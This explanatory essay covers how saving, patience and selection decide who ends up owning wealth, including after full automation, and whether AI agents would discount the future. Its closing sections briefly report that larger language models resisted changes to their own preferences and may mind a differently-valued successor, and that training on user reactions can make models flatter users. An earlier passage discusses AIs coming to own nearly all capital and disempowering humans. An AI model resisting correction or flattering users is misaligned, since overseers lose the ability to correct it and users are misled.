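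This weakens the case for accuracy considerably. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) studied two types of agent with such preferences, in cases where dislike of risk is the stronger of the two attitudes. For broad ranges of plausible parameter values, the less accurate type ends up dominating, or both types survive. One reason is that investors who think market prices are wrong expect a high return from betting against them. If they are willing enough to put off consumption, they save more, and the extra saving can outweigh what they lose on the bets. The optimist in Blume and Easley's example also won by saving more, but the accurate investor in that example had no way to bet against the mistake. In Borovička's model, the mistaken investor can survive even when every bet is available.

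These models favour an investor who is patient, stakes a moderate share of wealth on any one risk, and is willing to live modestly now to consume much more later. Accurate beliefs help when markets let people bet against one another's mistakes, but they matter less when saving decides the outcome. The most patient investor may have few of the other traits and lose to someone who discounts the future more. Winning doesn't require unusual foresight. A fund that held a slice of every asset would neither gain nor lose from other people's errors, and if it also spent a smaller share of its wealth each year than everyone else, its share of total wealth could keep growing without any forecasting.

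## What full automation would do to differences in saving

In the models of saving above, the most patient household can own all the capital and still receive only a minority of the economy's income, because everyone else earns wages. Capital's share of national income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. If machines could do all the work, that share might approach 100 per cent, and a family that had spent its capital would have no wages to live on.

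The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel think his argument was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can replace labour. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they ask who would then own the world.

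### Complements and substitutes

Capital and labour are gross complements if a larger capital stock lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Hammers and hands are complements because a third hammer does little for someone with two hands. As hammers accumulate, each hammer becomes less valuable and hands become more valuable. A robot that can do everything a worker does is a substitute for the worker, so additional robots are useful even if nobody is free to operate them.

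The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1, where the elasticity measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year, and a third of that goes to the owners of capital. Savers then double the capital stock while the number of workers stays the same.

| | Capital income | Wages | Capital's share |
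|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £33 billion | £67 billion | 33% |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | £24 billion | £96 billion | 20% |
| After, elasticity 2 | £54 billion | £76 billion | 41% |

With the low elasticity, doubling the amount of capital lowers the return on it so much that its owners earn less in total. Each owner may still gain by saving more, because most of the loss falls on the others. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert, who all dig new ones until the water is nearly worthless. With the high elasticity, saving raises the owners' income faster than wages. After capital had doubled ten times, it would receive 0.05 per cent of income with the low elasticity and 94 per cent with the high one, although wages would also have risen about elevenfold in the high case.

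Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They add that if it did, accumulating capital could sustain growth by itself and better technology could keep accelerating it, but the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries. Saving by the rich has therefore tended to raise wages, which limits how much that saving increases income inequality, although it does not stop patient households from accumulating the capital.

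### Whether capital's share would keep rising

Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, while wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Workers could therefore earn decent wages while together receiving almost none of the economy's income.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the share would fall so far. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), in the newsletter Economic Forces, he points out that easy substitution raises capital's share but does not by itself take it to 100 per cent. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls towards a third of its original level but never below it. Savers will keep adding capital for ever only if that floor covers both depreciation and their impatience. If AI hardware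 loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require 3 per cent, capital must pay 33 per cent however much of it exists. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 60 or 70 per cent of income.

The 30 per cent figure comes mostly from obsolescence, which is a weaker obstacle to accumulation than wear. Machines become obsolete because newer ones are better or cheaper, so the same saving buys more productive capacity. Albrecht's model also has only one kind of saver. If savers differ, the most patient household still ends up with all the capital, even if accumulation stops, as in Becker's model. The objection therefore applies to how much income the winners receive, not to the selection among savers.

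Accumulation might instead run short of funds, since workers also save and automation can cut their wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when the saving from capital and "artificial labour" is enough to fund further automation without workers' saving. They find that automation can bring the economy closer to this point even when it lowers total output, if it shifts enough income to owners whose saving funds further automation.

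Consumers could keep labour's share high by wanting things that only people can provide. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, gave the example of a doctor's work: machines do the paperwork, but patients still want to hear a diagnosis from a person. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, most spending could shift to such services. Trammell agreed that labour's share could go either way, but he expects people to keep spending their money on new machine-made goods. A Mongolian in the distant past might have predicted that people with enough yurts and yogurt would spend everything else on singers, without foreseeing the new goods they would buy instead.

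Selection among savers could help determine labour's share of income. Trammell observed that people who always want more of what capital can make have more reason to save than people who soon have enough. In the long run, the first group would own most of the wealth, and spending across the economy would come to resemble theirs. Even if most people today would rather spend on human company than on such goods, labour's share might depend mostly on the tastes of the few who prefer the goods.

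### Who would inherit the capital

Automation would make incomes more unequal even if everyone saved in the same way. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75 as wages vanished. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model this kind of effect in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, assuming that inequality in capital ownership stays constant.

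However, people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and a cheap house does not help make robots. Among American households, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95 even with equal saving rates, taxes and returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

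Equal investment returns would freeze the distribution of wealth only if people also saved equally. Scott Alexander's blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that inequality would freeze after full automation because AI would give everyone equally good investment advice, but its own example shows how much saving could matter. If money grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million at the start of the next year, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment.

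With no wages and a return on capital that does not fall, the economy resembles the earlier case in which the Elms and the Firs live off capital that pays a fixed return. According to Trammell and Patel, four things decide whose share lasts: starting rich, saving a great deal, investing roughly as the Kelly rule prescribes, and committing oneself and one's heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

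Starting rich matters most if large investors earn higher returns. Suppose the Firs begin richer and earn 6.5 per cent because they can buy into private firms, while the Elms earn 5 per cent. The Firs' wealth then grows at 4.5 per cent and the Elms' at 4 per cent, despite the Elms' lower discount rate. In that case, access to good investments would matter more than patience. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), lasting differences in returns like this one produce the concentration of wealth.

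Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time of Trammell and Patel's essay, and they expected small investors to remain at a disadvantage. By June 2026 Trammell thought it more likely that buying a share of the whole economy would get easier. In that case a richer family would start ahead but have no permanent advantage in growth, and a poorer family that saved more could eventually overtake it.

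The investing condition matches the earlier result that Kelly investors win among people who save equally and have the same opportunities. Trammell and Patel nevertheless advise people who start far behind to take unusually large risks. Most would go bust, but Trammell and Patel see no other way for them to catch up.

Many past fortunes lacked the fourth quality. After their owners died, heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Trammell calls these events "dissipation shocks". A ruined family can start again while people can still work, but under full automation it could probably never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 25 per cent could do that and still grow by about 20 per cent.

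Imas objected that few people want wealth for its own sake. Most eventually feel they have enough, or want admiration instead, and many past industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, since their wealth would grow faster than everyone else's. The arithmetic is sound, but the exceptions would have to live for a very long time or find successors who share their habits. A trust run by reliable machines might preserve those habits better than a family would.

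### Human heirs or AI owners

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises that they leave unstated. Humans must remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of their investments, and have property rights that hold at any scale, even over galaxies. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit more broadly criticizes economists who change a few parameters and assume that society's structure survives.

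Today new fortunes go largely to founders and early employees, which keeps old money from capturing all growth. Trammell and Patel say this churn will end when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Their prediction relies on the premise about human ownership. If AI entrepreneurs could keep what they earned, the churn would continue, but the new fortunes would belong to AIs. Kulveit, in a comment on the essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

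The AI researcher Beren Millidge had made a similar argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Landed aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Growth came from factories and railways, often under new owners, and an investor who held a share of every existing estate would have missed most of it. Millidge argues that even a small loss of share to newcomers compounds. If AIs gained 1 per cent of the human-owned share in each round of growth, humans would hold half of all capital after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230.

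That calculation assumes that AIs keep and reinvest what they gain, with none of it returning to humans. It also assumes that AIs can legally own property, as a factory owner in 1800 could. An AI without that right would have to leave its profits with a human or a company. Mowshowitz thinks a ban on AI ownership would be hard to sustain because AIs could hardly trade without property rights, and that AIs with those rights would end up with all the capital. Even under a ban, a foundation with AI trustees and instructions to reinvest could accumulate capital indefinitely under a human founder's name.

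Growiec and colleagues describe a case in which AIs respect human property and both groups accumulate capital side by side. The AIs' share still approaches 100 per cent, while inequality among humans may fall again after an initial rise. This outcome requires human-owned capital to stay in a slower economy that relies on human thinking. People who could buy shares in the AI economy would grow richer along with it, so much depends on whether Millidge is right that outsiders cannot buy a stake in everything.

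If AIs did become owners, those that saved and reinvested most would grow richer relative to the others, for the same reasons that human savers do. A collapse of property rights would be a more fundamental change, because wealth would then go to whoever could seize or defend it, however much others had saved.

### Taxes and spending rules

This selection would be hard to stop even with policies meant to reduce inequality. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel consider a flat tax on consumption whose proceeds are shared equally among everyone. Capital ownership still eventually becomes completely concentrated if large investors earn higher returns. To prevent that, they say, richer people's future taxes must take a larger proportion of their wealth.

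A steep tax on capital could do this if owners couldn't move their capital abroad. But robot factories need no local workforce, and high returns would let investors shift their capital quickly by placing new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a return of 5 per cent, and within a year at 100 per cent. The country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too strong for other countries to punish. Selection among states, favouring those that let capital accumulate, would then have replaced selection among savers.

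Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes discourage saving less than taxes on people's wealth during their lives, because people care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Mowshowitz expects the very rich to stop dying, which would leave few inheritances to tax. Giving everyone an equal stake in the capital stock would have only a temporary effect if people could sell their stakes, because impatient people would sell to patient ones. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these stakes.

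A minimum spending rule would directly limit the advantage of patience. If everyone had to spend at least 3 per cent of their wealth each year, the Elms and the Firs would both spend 3 per cent, and with equal returns neither would gain on the other. But it is hard to decide what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel note that some people would "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. The rule might then favour whoever was best at passing off investment as consumption. Another problem is waste, which Mowshowitz expects to be enormous if owners are forced to consume.

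### When large families would win

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann has argued that groups with high birth rates will come to dominate the world. Trammell and Patel disagree for a world in which income comes from capital. Under full automation, children would no longer grow up to earn wages, so each additional child would only divide the parents' wealth further. Suppose two families, the Ashes and the Birches, start with equal numbers and wealth and reinvest the same share of their income, but the Birches double in number every twenty-five years while the number of Ashes stays constant. After a century the families would still have equal total wealth, but each Birch would have a sixteenth as much as each Ash. The cost of raising so many children would probably leave the Birches further behind.

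If governments managed to cap inequality, the result would reverse. Suppose nobody may have more than 100 times the median income. Ten Birches become 10,240 after 250 years, while the Ashes still number ten. The median person is now a Birch, so if all Birches have the same income, the ten Ashes together can receive at most 1,000 times one Birch's income. The Birches then receive at least 91 per cent of all income, and their share rises each time their population doubles. Trammell and Patel think high birth rates would be an even more direct advantage than they are now, when having more children means a smaller inheritance and less money for education for each child.

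Alexander points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let one person have thousands or even millions of children. If each child were entitled to a basic income, someone would have to limit the number, and each family's growth would depend on how well it did under that limit.

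## Why humans discount the future and whether selection is changing that

Models of saving usually take people's discount rates as given. But people probably inherit some of their patience or impatience, and natural selection has acted on families for far longer than anyone has owned capital. If selection always favored the most patient families, as competition favors the most patient savers in Becker's model, everyone alive should by now be extremely patient. There are several theories of why they are not. Some economists also argue that patience has been rising for centuries.

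### Why a daughter's gain counts for half

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers considered a gene that leads a mother to give up something now so that her daughter can have more when she reaches the mother's present age. The daughter has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so it spreads only if her chances of survival rise by more than twice as much as the mother's fall. Halving a benefit's value over a generation of 28 years amounts to a discount rate of about 2.5 per cent a year.

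The general formula is:

discount rate = (ln 2) / *T* + *n*

Here *T* is the length of a generation in years and *n* is the population growth rate. Growth matters because one more descendant is a smaller share of a larger population. Rogers assumed that *n* was close to zero for most of human history. With a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, the formula gives 2.4 per cent. Rogers argued that long-term interest rates should settle near this figure, and thought they roughly had.

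Within a single life, the discounting in Rogers's model comes mostly from ageing, since an older woman can expect fewer future children. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, Rogers calculated that a woman of 20 should value a survival benefit at 40 about 53 per cent as much as the same benefit at 20. Her discount rate should be about 6 per cent a year over the first five of those years and less than 1 per cent over the last five.

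A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias objected that ageing explains most discounting and kinship very little, because a mother who did not age could keep the resources for her future self. In Rogers's model, long-run discounting requires both ageing and children who carry only some of their mother's genes. If the population is not growing, a woman who never aged could save for herself without any discount, and so could a woman who aged but saved for a cloned daughter who carried all her genes. The objection is stronger for short delays, where falling fertility explains why a 20-year-old should discount so steeply.

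The economists Robson and Szentes (2008) accepted Rogers's general approach but showed that the 2 per cent prediction does not follow from it. A 20-year-old mother who saves for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday needs her money to double in 20 years, which takes a return of 3.5 per cent a year. A 30-year-old who saves for her newborn's thirtieth birthday needs only 2.3 per cent, so no single interest rate can match both. Rogers also valued all newborns equally, although a child who will inherit more has better prospects. In Robson and Szentes's worked example, people who followed Rogers's measure would save too little.

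Later models disagree on how patience should change with age. Rogers predicted that children would discount slowly and young adults fastest. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* predicts that discount rates fall until the middle of life and then rise. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, find that younger people may well be "too impatient" and older people "too patient". These theories give plausible reasons for impatience but do not determine how much to expect.

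### Disasters that strike everyone

Another evolutionary argument, which does not rely on kinship, is that someone who postpones having a child may die first, and other people's descendants multiply in the meantime. Selection should therefore favour a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, point out that this rate would be very low. They cite estimates that yearly mortality in the human past ranged from 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at age sixty, while population growth averaged about zero. Studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent.

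Their explanation is that droughts, epidemics and food shortages struck whole populations at once. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent in an ordinary year, but rare disasters keep its long-run growth at zero. A disaster that kills the same share of every family leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so families gain or lose ground only in ordinary years. In those years, anyone who delays a birth falls behind by 2 per cent plus the ordinary death rate. Present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 per cent a year, which fits this pattern of steady growth and sudden collapse.

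With these figures, selection would favour a discount rate of about 3 to 6 per cent. For selection to favour a rate of 12 per cent, the population would have to grow by at least 8 per cent in ordinary years and double in under nine years, which is faster than people can reproduce. Shared disasters can therefore explain only part of the gap. Some of the rest may be measurement error, because a shortage of money or foresight can look like impatience.

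### What a Malthusian economy selects

In a Malthusian economy, population grows until income per head falls to subsistence. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, found that the people who survive under those conditions follow the golden rule of saving, which gives the highest consumption per head that every generation can sustain. A farming family that eats its seed corn can feed more children this year but fewer in every later year. A family that builds too many barns spends more on repairing the extra ones than they bring in. The survivors behave as if they cared equally about the enjoyment of every generation.

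Hansson and Stuart found no discounting between generations, whereas Rogers found that value halves from one generation to the next. The results differ because Hansson and Stuart treat children as genetic copies of their parents, which Rogers considers unrealistic. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) explains that the people who survive selection in Hansson and Stuart's model discount resources only at the long-run rate of population growth. Using European figures since 1500, Hansson and Stuart put that rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins adds that people in rich Western countries save well below the golden rule level, so they do not behave as the theory predicts.

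The theory also assumes that families who consume more leave more descendants. Collins (2011) notes in *Consumption and fitness* that the theory further assumes nobody steals what families save. If raiders regularly empty the granaries, a family may do better to eat its grain at once.

In all these theories, selection favours a particular level of patience. Under Rogers's assumptions, a gene that made a mother value her daughter's survival as highly as her own would die out, even though it would make her family richer. Past evolution therefore gives no general reason to expect patience to keep rising. For that to happen, something must have raised the favoured level, or people must still be far below it.

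### Whether patience has risen

The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 2007 that selection had made the English more patient before the Industrial Revolution. Stefanski and Trew summarise the evidence in *Patience Breeds Interest* (2019). Wills from Suffolk show that wealthier families around 1600 tended to have more children, and records of royal tenants suggest the same pattern as far back as the mid-thirteenth century. If these families were rich partly because they were patient, and their children took after them, patience would have spread through the population, a process Clark called "survival of the richest".

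But wills record wealth and heirs, not patience, and a family can become rich through luck or a good marriage. Even if the founder was patient, the descendants had to stay patient after dividing the estate. Stefanski and Trew also disagree with Clark about why richer families had more children. Clark attributes it to their wealth, while Stefanski and Trew argue that patience leads to both the wealth and the children.

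Stefanski and Trew start from the long fall in interest rates. The real rate on the safest loans fell from around 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to just over 1 per cent today, and the return on English land fell from around 10 per cent in the thirteenth century to between 1 and 2 per cent. Consumption growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose. By Ramsey's rule, that rise should have pushed interest rates up, so Stefanski and Trew conclude that the discount rate must have fallen.

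In their model, households decide how much to consume, how many children to raise and how much land to leave them. The total amount of land is fixed. Children give their parents pleasure now, but they are also a form of saving, because parents care how their children will live. Patient parents therefore raise more children, and each child inherits its parents' discount rate exactly. If a dynasty's discount rate is one percentage point lower than everyone else's, its population grows one percentage point a year faster. More patient dynasties therefore gain a larger share of the population as well as of the wealth, unlike the Ashes, who saved but had only enough children to replace themselves.

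Stefanski and Trew matched their model's distribution of patience in 2000 to a Danish experiment and a global survey, then ran the model backwards. The model implies that about nine people in ten had discount rates above 9 per cent in 1300, and that the median was between 6 and 7 per cent by 1900. The interest rate falls from about 11 per cent in 1300 to 6.3 per cent in 2000, according to the paper's approximate formula. They set the model to reach the 2000 figure, which they chose to match returns on shares. The rate on safe loans fell to just over 1 per cent, so this version of the model accounts for a little under half of the historical decline.

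They later made stronger claims. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (2023), which allows for changes in life expectancy and income, they say that selection can explain most of the decline. In the abstract of the published version (2024), they write that "selection alone is the key".

The weakest part of the case is the link between patience and family size. Stefanski and Trew tested it with a German survey in which people rated their own patience from 0 to 10. Among about 4,300 people aged 18 to 40, those who were one standard deviation more patient had about 0.05 more children, after allowing for age, income, sex and marital status. In the model, the same difference in patience makes a family line grow about 14 per cent more each generation. For couples who would otherwise have two surviving children, that means nearly 0.3 more, or five to six times the effect in the survey.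 The survey may understate the link, because self-ratings are crude and many respondents had not finished having children. It may also overstate the link, because the count includes children who already lived at home when their parents rated themselves, and raising children may make people more patient or make them think they are.

The fall in interest rates could also have other causes. Longer lives encourage saving, but Stefanski and Trew point out that life expectancy did not rise until the nineteenth century, long after rates began to fall. Increasing wealth also came too late to explain the start of the decline. A fall in the risk of default is harder to rule out. The series for safe loans is meant to avoid this problem by following the leading financial power of each period, from Genoa to Britain to the United States. But that makes it a poor record of inherited patience, because the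 lenders of one period were mostly not the ancestors of the next period's lenders. The English land series avoids this difficulty, and Clark argues that medieval land was already a very safe investment.

Patience may also have risen because parents taught it. The economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak (2016) compared regions by the crop yields their land could have supported before industrialisation. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (Delli Gatti, Grazzini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people whose ancestors lived where potential yields were higher are more patient today. A farmer who gets a large harvest from a little seed has more reason to wait for it. In Galor and Özak's model, such farmers learn to delay gratification and pass the habit on, and their success also allows them to have more children. Comparing present-day regions cannot easily separate the effect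 of teaching from the effect of patient farmers having more children.

Delli Gatti and colleagues propose a mechanism for changes in patience that does not depend on differences in family size. In their model, when the economy grows faster, patience is more rewarding and parents put more effort into teaching it. They found that parents made less of this effort in American areas hit harder by the Great Recession. They also found, in data going back to the fourteenth century, that patience rose after bursts of growth. However, they inferred patience from interest rates and growth, so this is not independent evidence that patience changed. They use the mechanism to explain fluctuations around the long trend, and selection could still have caused the trend itself.

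The evidence that selection has made people more patient is suggestive but weak. People differ in patience, and studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families find that patient parents tend to have patient children. Some surveys find that patient people have more children. But nobody measured patience in 1300, and the main evidence that it has risen is a fall in interest rates, which has several possible explanations. Any selection under way now is probably slow. Stefanski and Trew's 2019 formula implies that even if children inherited their parents' patience perfectly, the interest rate would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points over the next century.

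### Organisations free to reinvest

Organisations could become more patient much faster than families, because they can pass on a savings policy whole. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson argued that as people find ways other than sexual reproduction to pass on information, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should win. A parent passes on only half their genes to each child, but a foundation can hand all its rules to new trustees, and a machine that copied itself could also pass on everything.

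Hanson applies the idea to organisations in *Long Views Are Coming*. People usually control organisations, and they tend to act on short-term views. Their careers reinforce this tendency, since a planner can be ruined by a failed five-year plan but may retire before anyone finds out that a fifty-year plan was bad. Hanson suggests trying to find cultures in which ordinary people take longer views or, if that fails, freeing enough organisations from tight human control and letting them compete under conditions that reward long views. These organisations would resemble an investment fund that is allowed to reinvest everything it earns, and the winners would be the same as in the models of wealth selection.

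There is little sign of this yet. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one commenter suggested university endowments as an example. Another replied that endowments do not grow very fast, and that universities last because their status rankings rarely change. Most charities spend most of what they receive each year. A fund that kept everything would also need a legal system that allowed it to do so for centuries.

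Hanson admits that creating powerful entities whose preferences conflict with those of people alive at the time "gives me pause". But he argues that if ordinary people discount the future, refusing to create such entities means the future will always be neglected, which may be unacceptable. His argument assumes that an organisation selected for taking a long view would look after the future in general. However, a fund that competes by reinvesting needs to look after only its own assets, and it could do that for a thousand years without regard for the world around it.

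## Whether AI agents would be more patient than humans

People age, die, and pass on only half their genes to each child. Computer programs differ on all three points, which is a reason to expect AI agents to be more patient than people. But AIs could be impatient for reasons that don't apply to people. Researchers have begun to measure how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, choose between money now and money later.

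### Death, ageing, heirs and self-control

People have a reason to hurry because they may die before they benefit from waiting. An AI whose owner keeps a backup loses only what it has done since the last backup if a fire or a broken machine destroys it. It dies permanently only if somebody deletes every copy or nobody will pay to run one. But population growth also favours impatience, with or without backups. If a population of AIs doubled every year, an AI that delayed copying itself by a year would end up with half as many descendants as one that didn't. Selection could then favour AIs that hurried to copy themselves, even if none of them ever died.

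Ageing was Rogers's main reason for discounting within a single life. Software does not wear out, but if an AI sells its work, a newer model may do the same work better and more cheaply in two years, so the AI has reason to use its resources while it can still compete. An AI that lived off investments would not have this problem, since a share pays the same dividend to an old program as to a new one.

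The discounting that Rogers traced to imperfect inheritance would disappear for an AI that copied itself, because an exact copy inherits everything, but it would remain for an AI whose developer trained a new model to succeed it. If a new model took over every year and kept 90 per cent of what the previous one cared about, then by Rogers's reasoning the first model should discount benefits to its successors by about 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2.5 per cent for a human mother. The AI's rate is higher because its handovers are far more frequent, even though each one loses much less than a human handover does.

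Weak self-control is the easiest of the four to remove in principle, since a program can follow a fixed savings rule without feeling tempted. Agents built on language models would follow such a rule less dependably. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that they drift from their goals as tasks get longer, and that the software that shortens an agent's record of its work can silently erase its instructions. An agent that has lost the instruction to save will stop saving, as a tempted person would.

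### Replacement and other reasons for haste

Developers often train agents in episodes. In each episode, the agent attempts a task and gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Nothing that happens after the episode can change the score, so training neither rewards nor penalizes caring about later events. An agent that cared about the year 2200 could score just as well as one that cared only about the current episode, as long as it did the task.

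Training on users' reactions favours impatience more directly. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, expected language models to be impatient because users like to get a satisfactory answer straight away, without many follow-up questions. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) adds that long-term effects on users are harder to turn into frequent training signals, and that companies' revenue and retention targets reinforce the short-term focus. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that models trained on immediate preferences may favour instant gratification over people's long-term welfare. These arguments are about how a model treats its users, and a chatbot that flatters them might still save carefully if it had resources of its own. Owners can also produce short-term behaviour by setting short-term goals. For example, an AI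 told to raise this quarter's sales will concentrate on this quarter, whatever its own discount rate.

Replacement is a more general reason for haste. Suppose an agent values a benefit a year away at a fraction *β* of the same benefit today. Each year there is a chance *p* that a newer model replaces it, and it places no value on anything that happens after that. The fraction then falls to

*β*(1 − *p*)

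Cook and colleagues use this formula for a worker who may die. An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent has a *β* of about 0.99. If it also has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced each year, the fraction is 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495, so the agent behaves as if its discount rate were about 102 per cent. A benefit five years away then counts for 3 per cent of its full value. A person with the same *β* and a 1 per cent yearly chance of death would behave as if their rate were about 2 per cent.

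A 50% chance of replacement may be too low an estimate for current models. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, lists version dates of May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4 and September 2025 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro before the researchers could run one of their tests on it. The risk of shutdown has the same effect as the risk of replacement, as does the risk that a government or a thief will seize an AI's savings. An AI with no legal right to its property is in much the same position as the farmer whose granary is regularly raided.

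The formula assumes that the agent cares about nothing that happens after it is replaced. An AI that wanted a forest to stand for centuries would have no reason to discount the forest's future because a newer model would soon replace it, unless it expected the newer model to cut the trees down. Some evidence suggests that models might mind a successor with different values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models were less willing to accept changes to their own preferences.

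When an AI manages wealth for someone else, replacing the AI may not matter. An endowment could change its AI manager every four months and still save for a thousand years if it gave each manager the same instructions.

### Long tasks and distant goals

The ability to complete long tasks is separate from patience. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so its time horizon does not even measure how long it can keep working.

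A longer time horizon shows that a model can do more, but not how much it values later benefits. People's abilities and patience can differ in the same way. A ghostwriter who can work on a book for two years may still spend every advance in the week it arrives, and someone who cannot concentrate for an hour may leave a fortune to their great-grandchildren.

An agent's ability to complete a long task does not show that it will still be running later. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the length of a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once and its memory between sessions can all vary independently. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* says that deployed agents work through one episode and then stop, and that the user decides what they remember and when they start again. In the paper's trial, an agent worked for ten days to reproduce a published result and turned to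 a human about two dozen times. An agent like this can be very capable and still build up no savings between jobs.

An AI's choices about money are a poor guide to whether it cares about distant outcomes. An AI that wanted only a large forest in 2200 might take $100 today over $105 next year, because seedlings planted now would have longer to grow and spread. An AI with no concern for the future could choose the $105 because it had learned that 5 per cent is a good rate of interest.

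Poor planning can look like impatience in AIs, as in people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) built a model of choice with separate parameters for discounting and for the chance that an agent looks only one step ahead. They applied it to language models playing three games, one about a shared resource, and gave the language models standard preference tests. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played. The tests measured concern for other players, equality and the environment, but answers about patience may predict behaviour no better.

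### What language models choose

Early models appeared less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, estimated discount rates of roughly 170 to 220 per cent a year from GPT models' choices. At 200 per cent, a dollar due in a year is worth about 33 cents today. The rates were higher when the questions were in languages that mark the future tense strongly. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered models sums of up to $1,000 with delays from a month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than humans do.

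*EconEvals* found much lower rates in 16 models, the newest from November 2025. The researchers told each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. They repeated every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the trials. The table gives the yearly interest rates that best fit the choices of five of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays |
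|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |

Of the 16 models, GPT-5 mini had the lowest overall rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest. Newer models tended to be more consistent. Giving the user one of 36 names had no significant effect on six models, and differences between the models accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation.

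These are the most consistent results so far, but they may have little to do with patience. Most of the rates are close to ordinary interest rates, and a model that simply applied the interest rate a bank might pay would make the same choices. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, its output gave three reasons: the user might need the cash, the payer might default, and $5 was not worth the wait. None of these reasons involves valuing a benefit less just because it comes later. The models were also choosing on a user's behalf, and when the researchers specified the user's preferred interest rate, the models they tested followed it at least 94 per cent of the time on average.

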